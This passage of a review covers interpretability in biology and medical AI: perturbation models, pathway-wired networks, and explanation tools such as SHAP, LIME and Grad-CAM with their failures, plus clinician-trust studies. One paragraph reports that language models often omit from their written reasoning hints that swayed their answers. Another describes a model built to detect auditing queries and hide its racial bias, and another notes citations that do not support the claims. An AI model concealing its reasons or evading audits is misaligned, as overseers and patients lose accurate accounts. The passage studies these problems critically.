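Newer results are mixed on whether deep models outperform simple ones. In *STRAND* (2026), a deep model scored 7.11 to 7.23 on a test of distinguishing perturbations, while a linear baseline scored at chance, 5.0. But that baseline used the DNA sequence around each gene, not the perturbation data that had helped linear models most in 2025. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) also reports a network that outperformed several simple methods. In November 2026, however, *The Delta Gap* reported that a trivial linear baseline outperformed every deep variant tested, and *How Far Can Linear Go?* described a linear method that beat three deep models on cell lines absent from the training data.

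Part of the disagreement is about metrics. Most genes barely respond to a perturbation, so a prediction of "no change" can correlate very well with total gene activity while missing every effect of the experiment. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, considers the question open because foundation models do better on some metrics, and it advises choosing a metric that suits the intended use. Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) suggested in a workshop talk that researchers could predict something else, such as how fast cells multiply or how strongly they contract.

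A model that predicts effects well may not help to find their causes. *How Far Can Linear Go?* cites a benchmark in which models had to identify the gene responsible for a change in a cell. In unfamiliar cell lines, networks designed to predict effects did little better than chance.

### Networks wired like a cell

Another approach is to build known biology into the network. An ordinary network connects every node in one layer to every node in the next. A biologically wired network, sometimes called a visible neural network, connects only the nodes that are linked in a catalogue of genes and processes. Training can adjust the weights of those connections, and the weights between unlinked nodes stay at zero.

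*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes DCell, a network of this kind for baker's yeast. Its inputs represent genes, and the user marks which ones a strain lacks. The nodes in the next layers represent 2,526 parts and processes of the cell, from small protein complexes to large systems, and the output is the strain's growth. After training on several million genotypes, DCell predicted growth nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements, and about as well as an unconstrained network, according to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine*. If deleting a gene strongly changes the node for DNA repair, a biologist can suspect that the gene affects DNA repair and test that.

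DCell's predictions seemed to depend on its wiring. UC San Diego's *How a Yeast Cell Helps Crack Open the 'Black Box'* (2018) reports that DCell could no longer predict growth when the team deliberately connected ribosomes, which make proteins, to the unrelated process of cell suicide.

*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes P-NET, a neural network trained on 1,013 prostate cancers to distinguish primary tumours from advanced, treatment-resistant ones. Its first layer takes a tumour's mutations and its extra or missing gene copies. The next layer has one node per gene, and the nodes in later layers stand for pathways, from narrow ones to broad processes such as the cell cycle. P-NET had an AUC of 0.93, higher than logistic regression and decision trees. On tumours from two other studies, it correctly classified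 73% of the primary cancers and 80% of the metastatic ones.

P-NET is not a white-box model, although its named nodes are easier to discuss than anonymous ones. Its developers needed a feature attribution method to work out which genes mattered most to its predictions. Well-known prostate cancer genes topped the list, and *MDM4*, whose protein restrains the tumour suppressor p53, ranked further down. When they tested *MDM4* in the laboratory, disabling it with the gene editor CRISPR slowed the growth of several prostate cancer cell lines, and a drug that blocks the MDM4 protein worked better in cells with intact p53.

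This is good evidence that *MDM4* matters in these cells, but weaker evidence that P-NET was needed to find it. Extra copies of *MDM4* were also much more common in the resistant tumours, which a simple count would have shown.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET 50 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The retrained networks predicted about as well as the original, and many nodes kept similar importance scores. But other nodes' scores changed considerably, and in two of the six layers the original network's top node ranked second after retraining.

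They then shuffled the outcomes among the patients, so that there was nothing real to learn. Some nodes still scored highly every time, because many connections in the catalogue run through them. *TP53*, the gene for p53, scored lower in the network trained on real outcomes than in those trained on shuffled ones, so its high ranking came from the wiring. *MDM4* stayed above its shuffled score, as did *AR*, the gene for the androgen receptor. The *MDM4* finding therefore held up in both the retraining and the laboratory experiments, but a biologist who had followed up *TP53* because of P-NET's ranking would have been relying on an artifact of the catalogue.

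Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, replaced the real pathways in 15 published models with random ones, keeping the number of connections the same. The random versions performed as well as the originals in 12 cases and better in three. They also picked out similar genes. In one model, 21 of the 100 top-ranked features were linked to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 when they were random. The advantage of pathway-based networks over ordinary ones may therefore come from having fewer weights to learn, which helps when there are only a few hundred patients.

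DCell's failure with misplaced ribosomes suggests the opposite. DCell was trained on several million yeast genotypes, and Caranzano and colleagues suggest that pathways may be more informative in simpler organisms, where there is less biology for the catalogues to omit.

Miller, Roman and colleagues, who developed P-NET, later tested what it learns by planting known signals in simulated data (*Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, 2025). It tended to pick up genes that acted separately and often missed combinations it could have detected. In real patient data, adding inherited mutations didn't improve the predictions, but it raised *BRCA2*, an established risk gene, from 388th to 78th in the model's ranking of 4,854 genes. Two versions of a model can therefore predict equally well but lead a biologist to study different genes.

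### Why biologists accept AlphaFold

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It has tens of millions of weights that nobody can interpret, and its calculation doesn't resemble the physical process by which a protein folds. *Quantitative Modelling in Stem Cell Biology and Beyond* uses it as an example of a model that is, strictly speaking, wrong but makes excellent predictions. Biologists still use it, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

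Accuracy explains much of this. In a 2020 blind contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had solved but not yet published, most of AlphaFold's predictions came close to the experimental results. AlphaFold also gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists can usually trust the precise position of an amino acid that scores above 90. A score below 50 means the prediction is unreliable, and that stretch of the protein may have no fixed shape. Like calibrated risks, the scores let users decide how much to rely on each prediction without understanding how the model produced it.

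Biologists can also check a predicted molecular structure by determining it with X-rays or an electron microscope, and measurements that don't fit the prediction will expose the error. A doctor can't check a patient's predicted 14% risk of death this way, because neither the patient's death nor their survival would show that 14% was wrong.

AlphaFold's predictions are also readable. A biologist can look at a predicted structure, see which amino acids line a pocket and work out how a drug might fit there. How the model arrived at the structure is opaque, but few people who use the structure need to know that. AlphaFold doesn't explain how proteins fold, and a confident prediction can still mislead if the protein changes shape when a drug binds. Gene-perturbation models have no comparable record. *TxPert*, from a company laboratory that builds them, contrasts the progress in protein structure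 with deep perturbation models that sometimes perform worse than even untrained baselines.

### Searching inside protein and genome models

Some researchers hope to learn biology by looking inside opaque networks. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in large collections of protein sequences, and to do that well they may have to pick up patterns that biologists haven't noticed. These patterns are hard to find because a single node usually responds to many unrelated things.

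A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Researchers look at which sequences switch a feature on and try to name it, for example as a zinc binding site. The features have the same weakness as P-NET's rankings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research on AI models in general, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Common, clear features tend to be stable, but rare ones vary a good deal, and an undiscovered biological pattern is more likely to be rare.

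Repeated searches of a network seem to identify larger components more consistently. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, detect repeated stretches of sequence, and runs its search for the components involved with five random seeds. In ESM-3, 149 of the 180 attention heads (units that compare positions in a sequence) turned up in at least four of the five searches, compared with only 3,394 of 9,461 individual neurons. The paper explains how the models find repeats, which biologists could already find by other means, so it makes no new claim about proteins for a laboratory to test.

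Most of the evidence for named features comes from matching them to a database. If a feature switches on at known zinc-binding sites, the network has probably learned to recognise them, but biologists knew about those sites already. A feature that matches nothing might be a discovery or an accident of training, and finding out which requires an experiment.

Researchers have done experiments of this kind with narrower networks. In 2021 Žiga Avsec and colleagues published BPNet, which predicts from DNA sequence where certain proteins bind in mouse stem cells. By analysing the trained network, they found the short DNA patterns it relied on, and signs that one protein often helps another bind nearby without the second helping the first as much. They then used CRISPR to change individual DNA letters in living cells, and binding changed in the direction the network had predicted.

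## How explanation tools work and where they fail

Biologists can test what they find inside a network by changing DNA in living cells, but a doctor looking at a high-risk alert can't run such an experiment. The software may instead come with an explanation tool, which adds a bar chart, a heat map or a paragraph of text to the prediction. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. This is hard to check because people only need the tool when they can't read the model.

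An invented model that is small enough to read gets around this problem. It predicts a patient's risk of death from two findings, A and B:

| Findings | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| A alone | 20% |
| B alone | 10% |
| Both | 40% |

For a patient with both findings, an explanation has to account for the 30 points between 10% and 40%.

### SHAP: dividing the credit

The best-known feature attribution method is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases it on a game theory rule for dividing winnings among cooperating players. SHAP adds the findings one at a time, measures how far each one moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order.

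If A comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and B then raises it to 40%. A has contributed 10 points and B 20. If B comes first, it contributes nothing, and A then contributes 30. The averages are 20 points for A and 10 for B. In general, the credit for input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when the model is given only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two findings, the fraction is always ½, so A gets ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 20.

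The credits always add up to the difference between the starting risk and the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of assigning credit does this while also giving absent inputs no credit and never lowering an input's credit when its contribution grows.

Even so, different models can produce the same credits. Suppose a second model predicts 10% with neither finding, 30% with A, 20% with B and 40% with both. SHAP again gives 20 points to A and 10 to B, but B adds 10 points for everyone in this model, whereas in the first it adds nothing unless A is present. A doctor who sees "B: +10" and expects a patient with B alone to have a 20% risk would be right about the second model but wrong about the first.

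For larger models, the software estimates the credits from a sample of input combinations, because there are too many to test them all. The pneumonia records had 46 inputs, which can be present or absent in about 70 trillion combinations. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. It often treats the inputs as independent, so it may pair one patient's high creatinine with another's normal urea, although the two usually rise together. Part of the explanation then comes from predictions about patients who don't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a reporting checklist, treats correlated inputs as a known cause of failure that researchers should acknowledge.

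The credits also depend on the comparison group. For logistic regression with independent inputs, an input's credit in log-odds is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the comparison group's average. The invented pneumonia model gave age a weight of 0.04 per year. In a hospital where patients are 60 on average, a 70-year-old gets a credit of +0.4 for age. In one where they are 75 on average, the same model makes the same prediction for this patient, but the credit is −0.2, so the chart shows age as lowering the risk.

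### LIME: a simple model around one patient

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a local surrogate, which is a small readable model that imitates the black box only for cases close to the patient's. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many variations of the patient's data by switching some findings off. On a scan, grey out some patches.
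2. Run the black box on every variation.
3. Give more weight to variations that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model with a few inputs to the results, and show its weights.

Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the black box *f* near the patient *x*, and π sets how quickly weight falls with distance from *x*. The second term penalizes the complexity of *g*.

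For the patient with both findings, there are only four variations to try. If they all count equally, the best linear model starts at 5% and adds 20 points for A and 10 for B. It gives the patient a risk of 35%, compared with the black box's 40%. If a variation's weight is halved for each finding switched off, A adds 23 points and B adds 13. As the neighbourhood shrinks towards the patient, A's contribution approaches 30 points and B's approaches 20. In the limit, the surrogate reproduces the 40% but gives a patient with neither finding a risk of −10%.

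So A's importance ranges from 20 to 30 depending on a setting that the doctor never sees. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly curved even close to the patient, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting how well the surrogate fits. With many inputs, LIME also has to draw its variations at random, so two runs on the same patient can list different factors. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty.

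LIME can still expose a badly built model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort online messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-back messages correctly. LIME revealed a fault the accuracy figure had hidden: the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identity number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, which a list of influential inputs would reveal at once.

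### Heat maps on scans

A single pixel means little to a radiologist, so tools for scans usually produce a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the output. The most common method, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), uses the last image-processing layer of the network. This layer produces a stack of small grids, each showing where in the image one learned pattern occurs.

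Grad-CAM first calculates how much the score for a finding, such as pneumonia, would rise if each cell of a grid became slightly more active. The average over the cells is that grid's weight. It then multiplies the grids by their weights, adds them together and sets negative cells to zero:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

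The score is *y*, the *k*th grid is *A*ᵏ, and *Z* is the number of cells in a grid. The software stretches the result *L* over the scan.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grids were 14 by 14. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, wider than many lung nodules. Other saliency methods trace the score back to individual pixels. Their maps are sharper, but some of these methods produce maps that look almost the same for two different diagnoses.

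Some networks calculate their score by averaging each grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights. In these networks, the map before clipping is the score itself, spread out over the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that such a map is therefore not independent evidence about the decision.

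### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the patient's data that would change the model's output. The invented pneumonia model predicted a 25% risk of death for a confused 70-year-old. It would have predicted 10% if the patient were not confused, or were confused but only 42. The software searches for the smallest change that moves the prediction past a chosen threshold. For scans, a second network can generate an altered image in which the classifier no longer detects the disease.

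Counterfactuals are exactly true of the model, because the software has run the model on the altered patient data. But there may be many of them, and someone has to choose which to show. One that lowers the patient's age to 42 is useless to the patient, who can't get younger. One that gives a 10% risk if the patient were not confused could mislead, because clearing the confusion with a drug would not cut the risk to 10% if the infection that caused it remained.

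Some explanation tools show similar cases. The network computes a list of numbers for each scan, and the tool displays the stored scans whose numbers are closest to the patient's, along with their diagnoses. A radiologist can then judge by eye whether the cases are alike. However, two scans may have similar numbers because the same machine took them, and the display doesn't show why the numbers are similar.

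### Maps that ignore the network

A heat map that is faithful to a network should change when the network does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained weights remained. Grad-CAM maps and simple gradient maps changed. Maps from two sharper methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects in a picture without any training. An overlay that traces the ribs and heart will look convincing on any chest X-ray, whatever the network has learned.

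In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the randomisation test with eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs and two failed on images of pneumonia. Guided Backprop, which had failed in 2018, passed on both. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) helps explain the discrepancy. The test's result depends on the images, and Guided Backprop also passed on tasks designed to control for this. The earlier results for particular methods are therefore less certain than they seemed.

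Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. Chapagai and colleagues ran it in 2026 on Grad-CAM with two networks. Grad-CAM passed easily on both, with correlations near zero between maps from the trained and randomised networks, but the maps failed to identify the networks' mistakes.

### Maps that miss the disease

Arun and colleagues also measured how well the maps picked out abnormal areas, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored from 0.02 to 0.22, and a network trained specifically to outline the area scored 0.40. A fixed shape, the same for every patient, was made by averaging the outlines in the training and validation images. It scored 0.14 on average, as well as or better than most of the methods, though its score varied widely from patient to patient. For pneumonia, the equivalent fixed map beat seven of the eight. XRAI, the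 best method on both datasets, failed the randomisation test on both because its maps depended too little on what the network had learned.

Chapagai and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. A vision transformer is a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark a single point placed it correctly 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely between diseases. The convolutional network's maps correctly located enlarged hearts in 96% of cases at the first hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining in only 5% in Hanoi.

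A map can highlight the wrong place and still be faithful, because the network may really have used something irrelevant, such as a marker on the film. Such a map would be especially useful to a doctor because it would warn that the output might be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues therefore tested whether maps can give this warning. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

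Researchers measured how strongly each explanation map concentrated on the chest instead of the rest of the image. At the first hospital, a correct flag from the convolutional network had a more concentrated map than a false one 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was from the threshold, was higher for the correct flag 65% of the time. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector never improved it by more than 0.011. The convolutional network's flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the first hospital, after allowing for confidence, but more often right in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi cut the rate of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50%.

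The measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong part of the lung as heat on the chest, and a radiologist might notice more in the map. But the maps did worse than the confidence score the network already produces, so a hospital that wants a warning should probably display that score first.

### How to test for faithfulness

Researchers now also test maps by deleting the areas a map ranks as most important and measuring how quickly the network's confidence drops. A quick drop means the map had found something the network was using. Removing part of a scan is difficult, though. A black square, for example, is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the square instead of to the missing tissue.

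*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared ways of removing tissue from breast MRI scans to test explanations of a transformer that classified them. Lower scores are better, because they mean that the network's confidence dropped faster as areas were removed. When black squares covered the removed areas, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 of a random ranking of the areas. When the network was instead blocked from processing those areas, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The choice of test therefore affects whether Grad-CAM looks faithful, and it also changed which of the seven methods scored best. The second test is better because it doesn't introduce artificial marks. But the network was right on only 57% of the test scans, so the rankings may not carry over to a more accurate network.

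Developers can also train a network so that its heat maps fall on the lesion. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns against reading the better-placed maps as more faithful. This training rewards maps for highlighting the lesion, and it could improve their placement without changing what the network relies on.

### Explanations that disagree or deceive

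In the invented model, SHAP gave finding A 20 points and LIME could give it 30. Both values are correct because the methods measure different things. SHAP averages a finding's contribution over every order in which the findings can be added, while LIME, with a very small neighbourhood, measures the effect of removing one finding.

Explanation methods also disagree about real alerts. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed two cases to 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses. A model had correctly predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that each patient would get worse, and two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that had triggered the alarm first, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both methods included it but ranked it differently. The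 researchers chose the cases to show such differences, so the study doesn't measure how often methods disagree. The clinicians did not mind the disagreement much as long as the alert was accurate.

Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME by how strongly their maps concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, and LIME agreed only weakly with either. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed, and Grad-CAM differed from both. Which methods agreed depended on the network, so a hospital can't simply choose the method that usually agrees with the others. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, report the same disagreement in research on brain scans, where there is no agreed way to tell which explanation is right.

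People can also manipulate explanations. Poolpol and colleagues cite experiments in which invisibly small changes to an image altered its saliency map. Dylan Slack and colleagues found a more worrying trick in 2020. SHAP and LIME query a model with artificial records, which often look different from real ones, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them. Slack and colleagues built one that classified real people from the COMPAS data by race alone, but switched to an irrelevant input whenever a record looked artificial. LIME's explanations then pointed to the irrelevant input. A supplier who keeps a model secret but provides explanations is therefore asking the hospital to trust both. A published point score prevents this trick because the hospital can read the calculation that produces the risk.

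### Networks built to be partly readable

Some developers build the explanation into the network. In a concept bottleneck, a design that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2020, the network first scores features that doctors have names for, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing on a knee X-ray. A smaller model then calculates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A radiologist who thinks the network has missed a spur can correct the score and get a new prediction, which isn't possible with a heat map.

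On knee X-rays, the design did not reduce accuracy. Its typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 of a severity grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, it named the wrong species 20% to 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The loss of accuracy probably depends on whether the named concepts cover what matters in the image. Experts must also label the concepts in the training images, which is expensive. The first stage remains a black box, so a reader can see that the network found a bone spur but not how. If developers train both stages together, a concept's score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, which makes the score harder to interpret.

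Prototype networks, like the bird classifier that Rudin described, compare parts of an image with stored examples. In *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, Chen, Alfred and colleagues (2024) arranged such comparisons in a decision tree and tested the model on three large collections of chest X-rays. The smallest trees were less accurate than ResNet-152, a standard deep network. The tree became more accurate than ResNet-152 at complexity level 15 on one collection and level 31 on the other two, on a scale that starts at 1. The simplest tree also had the widest gaps between patient groups in the share of disease it detected. A partly readable network can therefore match a black box on X-rays, but the reader has to follow a much bigger tree.

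### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can generate justifications for their own outputs, which Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call self-explanation in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. To a doctor, such text looks more like a colleague's account than a bar chart does. The model may use the written steps, because it processes them before answering. But it learned to write text that reads well, and nothing guarantees that the steps are complete.

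In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. They then looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, which shows the hint influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the method would work on any model. Similarly, a clinical model could adopt a suspected diagnosis from a referral letter and then write a paragraph that derives it from the symptoms.

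Models that read scans have a similar problem. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports what its title states. If a model can answer without the X-ray, its description of a shadow in the left lung is weak evidence that the shadow influenced the answer. Checking where such a model focuses isn't always reassuring either. In *XBench* (2025), CLIP, a general-purpose model, focused most strongly on the correct area of a chest X-ray only 7.4% of the time on average. Models designed to match report text to image regions did much better.

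Citations are easier to check, because a doctor can open the link and see whether the source supports the claim. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that even when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, the pages it cited did not support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. When the source does support the claim, the doctor has a reason to believe it, even if the model reached the answer some other way and found the citation afterwards. A citation is therefore more useful for justifying the advice than for explaining the model.

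### The case against explanation tools, and a reply

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on these tools in medicine in a 2021 article, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map shows where a network found something important, but not what it found. The highlighted area on a chest X-ray may contain a cloudy patch of lung, the edge of the heart and a change in image texture caused by the machine. The doctor has to guess which one mattered, and is likely to guess the one that makes medical sense. Ghassemi and her colleagues argued that explanations can't provide reassurance about an individual patient and that thorough validation is a more direct way to earn trust, but they accepted that the tools help developers find faults in a model as a whole. Ghassemi also contributed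 to the 2026 paper by Afroogh and colleagues, which goes further by calling for experts to certify how well a system performs instead of explaining its outputs after the fact.

Rudin's more basic objection is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. A doctor can't tell whether the explanation is wrong for a particular patient. For example, in the table of findings A and B, two different models had the same SHAP chart because two credits cannot carry all the information in four risks.

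Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not be enough to catch a model's mistakes. For the model that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia, a faithful SHAP chart for an asthmatic patient would show asthma lowering the risk, and a faithful counterfactual would state that the risk would be higher without asthma. Both would describe the model correctly, but neither would label the pattern as a mistake, because the tools have access only to the model and the records, and the error lies in what the records leave out. A doctor would still have to notice the pattern and know that it was dangerous. An unfaithful explanation would be worse, since it might leave out asthma altogether.

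Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) that critics expect too much of these explanations. They argue that human experts also give reasons that don't match how their brains reached a judgement, yet colleagues rely on those reasons, and that science makes good use of simplified models that are literally false. In their view, an approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change with the patient's data and, together with facts about how developers built and tested the system, help justify a decision. They also cite a study in which radiologists read X-rays more accurately with heat maps. They don't claim that explanations solve the black-box problem, which they think has several parts that need different remedies.

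They are right that an explanation doesn't have to be exact to be useful. LIME only approximated the message classifier, but it exposed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. But scientists know roughly where a simplified model fails. A pharmacologist knows, for example, that the one-compartment drug equation fails for drugs that collect in fat. Explanation tools seldom come with a warning about where they fail. A doctor who used the SHAP chart to predict the risk for a patient with B alone would get 20%, when the model gives 10%.

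Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining several explanations so that no single one misleads. This could reduce random variation, such as differences between two runs of LIME, but it helps less when the methods measure different things. If SHAP assigns A 20 points and LIME assigns it 30, the average is 25, which is neither A's average contribution nor the effect of removing it.

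## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

A doctor might benefit from an explanation that misdescribes a model, or ignore one that is exactly right. Researchers therefore study the effects of explanations by giving clinicians advice with and without them. They measure acceptance by asking clinicians how much they trust the advice, and reliance by recording what they decide.

### Trust ratings

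Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched for studies up to March 2023 that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Only 10 of the 778 articles they screened qualified. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no effect on it in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as the type of explanation. All ten studies had a moderate or higher risk of bias.

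Some of the ten studies support only weak conclusions. One had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. A third used radiologists' confidence in their own readings as a stand-in for trust. The largest, by Liu and colleagues, surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who thought an AI system's results were more explainable were also more inclined to trust it. Because this is a correlation between two opinions, it doesn't show that adding an explanation to a system would raise trust.

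Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Some used several measures. In 41, clinicians rated their own trust, for example in a questionnaire. Only 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the advice, and only 6 checked whether clinicians trusted the advice more when it was right. Trust, confidence or willingness to use the system rose in 28 of the 57. Strong and colleagues concluded that too few studies measured reliance to show how far it differs from stated trust.

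Trust can also rise for poor reasons. In a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no real content could produce about as much stated trust as genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this study, though they defend explanation tools.

Trust ratings can change while decisions stay the same. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose 40 simulated lung cases each with the help of a conversational AI. The AI explained its diagnoses using a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Highlighted text got the highest trust ratings, and decision trees took the least mental effort, but the doctors were about equally accurate with all four. They chose between three diagnoses and were right more than 95% of the time, so a better format could have improved their accuracy only slightly.

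### Advice with and without an explanation

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from an AI or an experienced radiologist, and showed it with or without a mark on the image where the problem could be seen.

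The marks raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.7% among the non-radiologists and by a non-significant 3.4% among the radiologists. Gaube and colleagues concluded that non-experts benefit more. This is plausible, but the two gains are not far apart, and a significant result in only one group doesn't prove that the groups differ. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists substantially too. The marks barely changed how confident either group felt about its diagnoses.

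All the advice in this experiment was correct, so the marks helped doctors find real abnormalities, which heat maps from real networks often miss. Such studies can only show the benefit of following good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, another experiment in which explanations helped, also used only correct advice and lists this as a limitation.

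Explanations have added little in some other experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Comparing only the first and last figures could make the heat map seem responsible for a gain that came almost entirely from the prediction.

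*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* had a similar result. In this study, which also found that doctors' opinions of an explanation did not match its effect on them, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 simulated patients. The AI's suggestions significantly influenced the doses, but a simple display of which inputs mattered most did not increase that influence.

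Hatherley and colleagues describe an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest X-rays when the AI's predictions came with heat maps than when they came alone. The heat maps also made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Helping doctors tell good advice from bad is more useful than making them follow advice more often, and harder to achieve.

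The type of explanation may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X-ray advice that Prinster and colleagues published in 2024. Some radiologists saw local explanations, which pointed to features of the patient's own image, and others saw global ones, which used typical examples. Those who saw local explanations were more accurate and more receptive to the advice, but they were largely unaware of the influence, which makes it hard to correct for when the advice is wrong.

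Kraft and colleagues ran an experiment with eight professionals who score sleep recordings. Each marked the brief disruptions called arousals in about 12 hours of recordings. They worked alone, with a deep network's marks, or with those marks plus confidence scores and charts of the signals that had influenced the network. Kraft and colleagues call this last form of assistance "white-box", but it used the same opaque network with explanations added.

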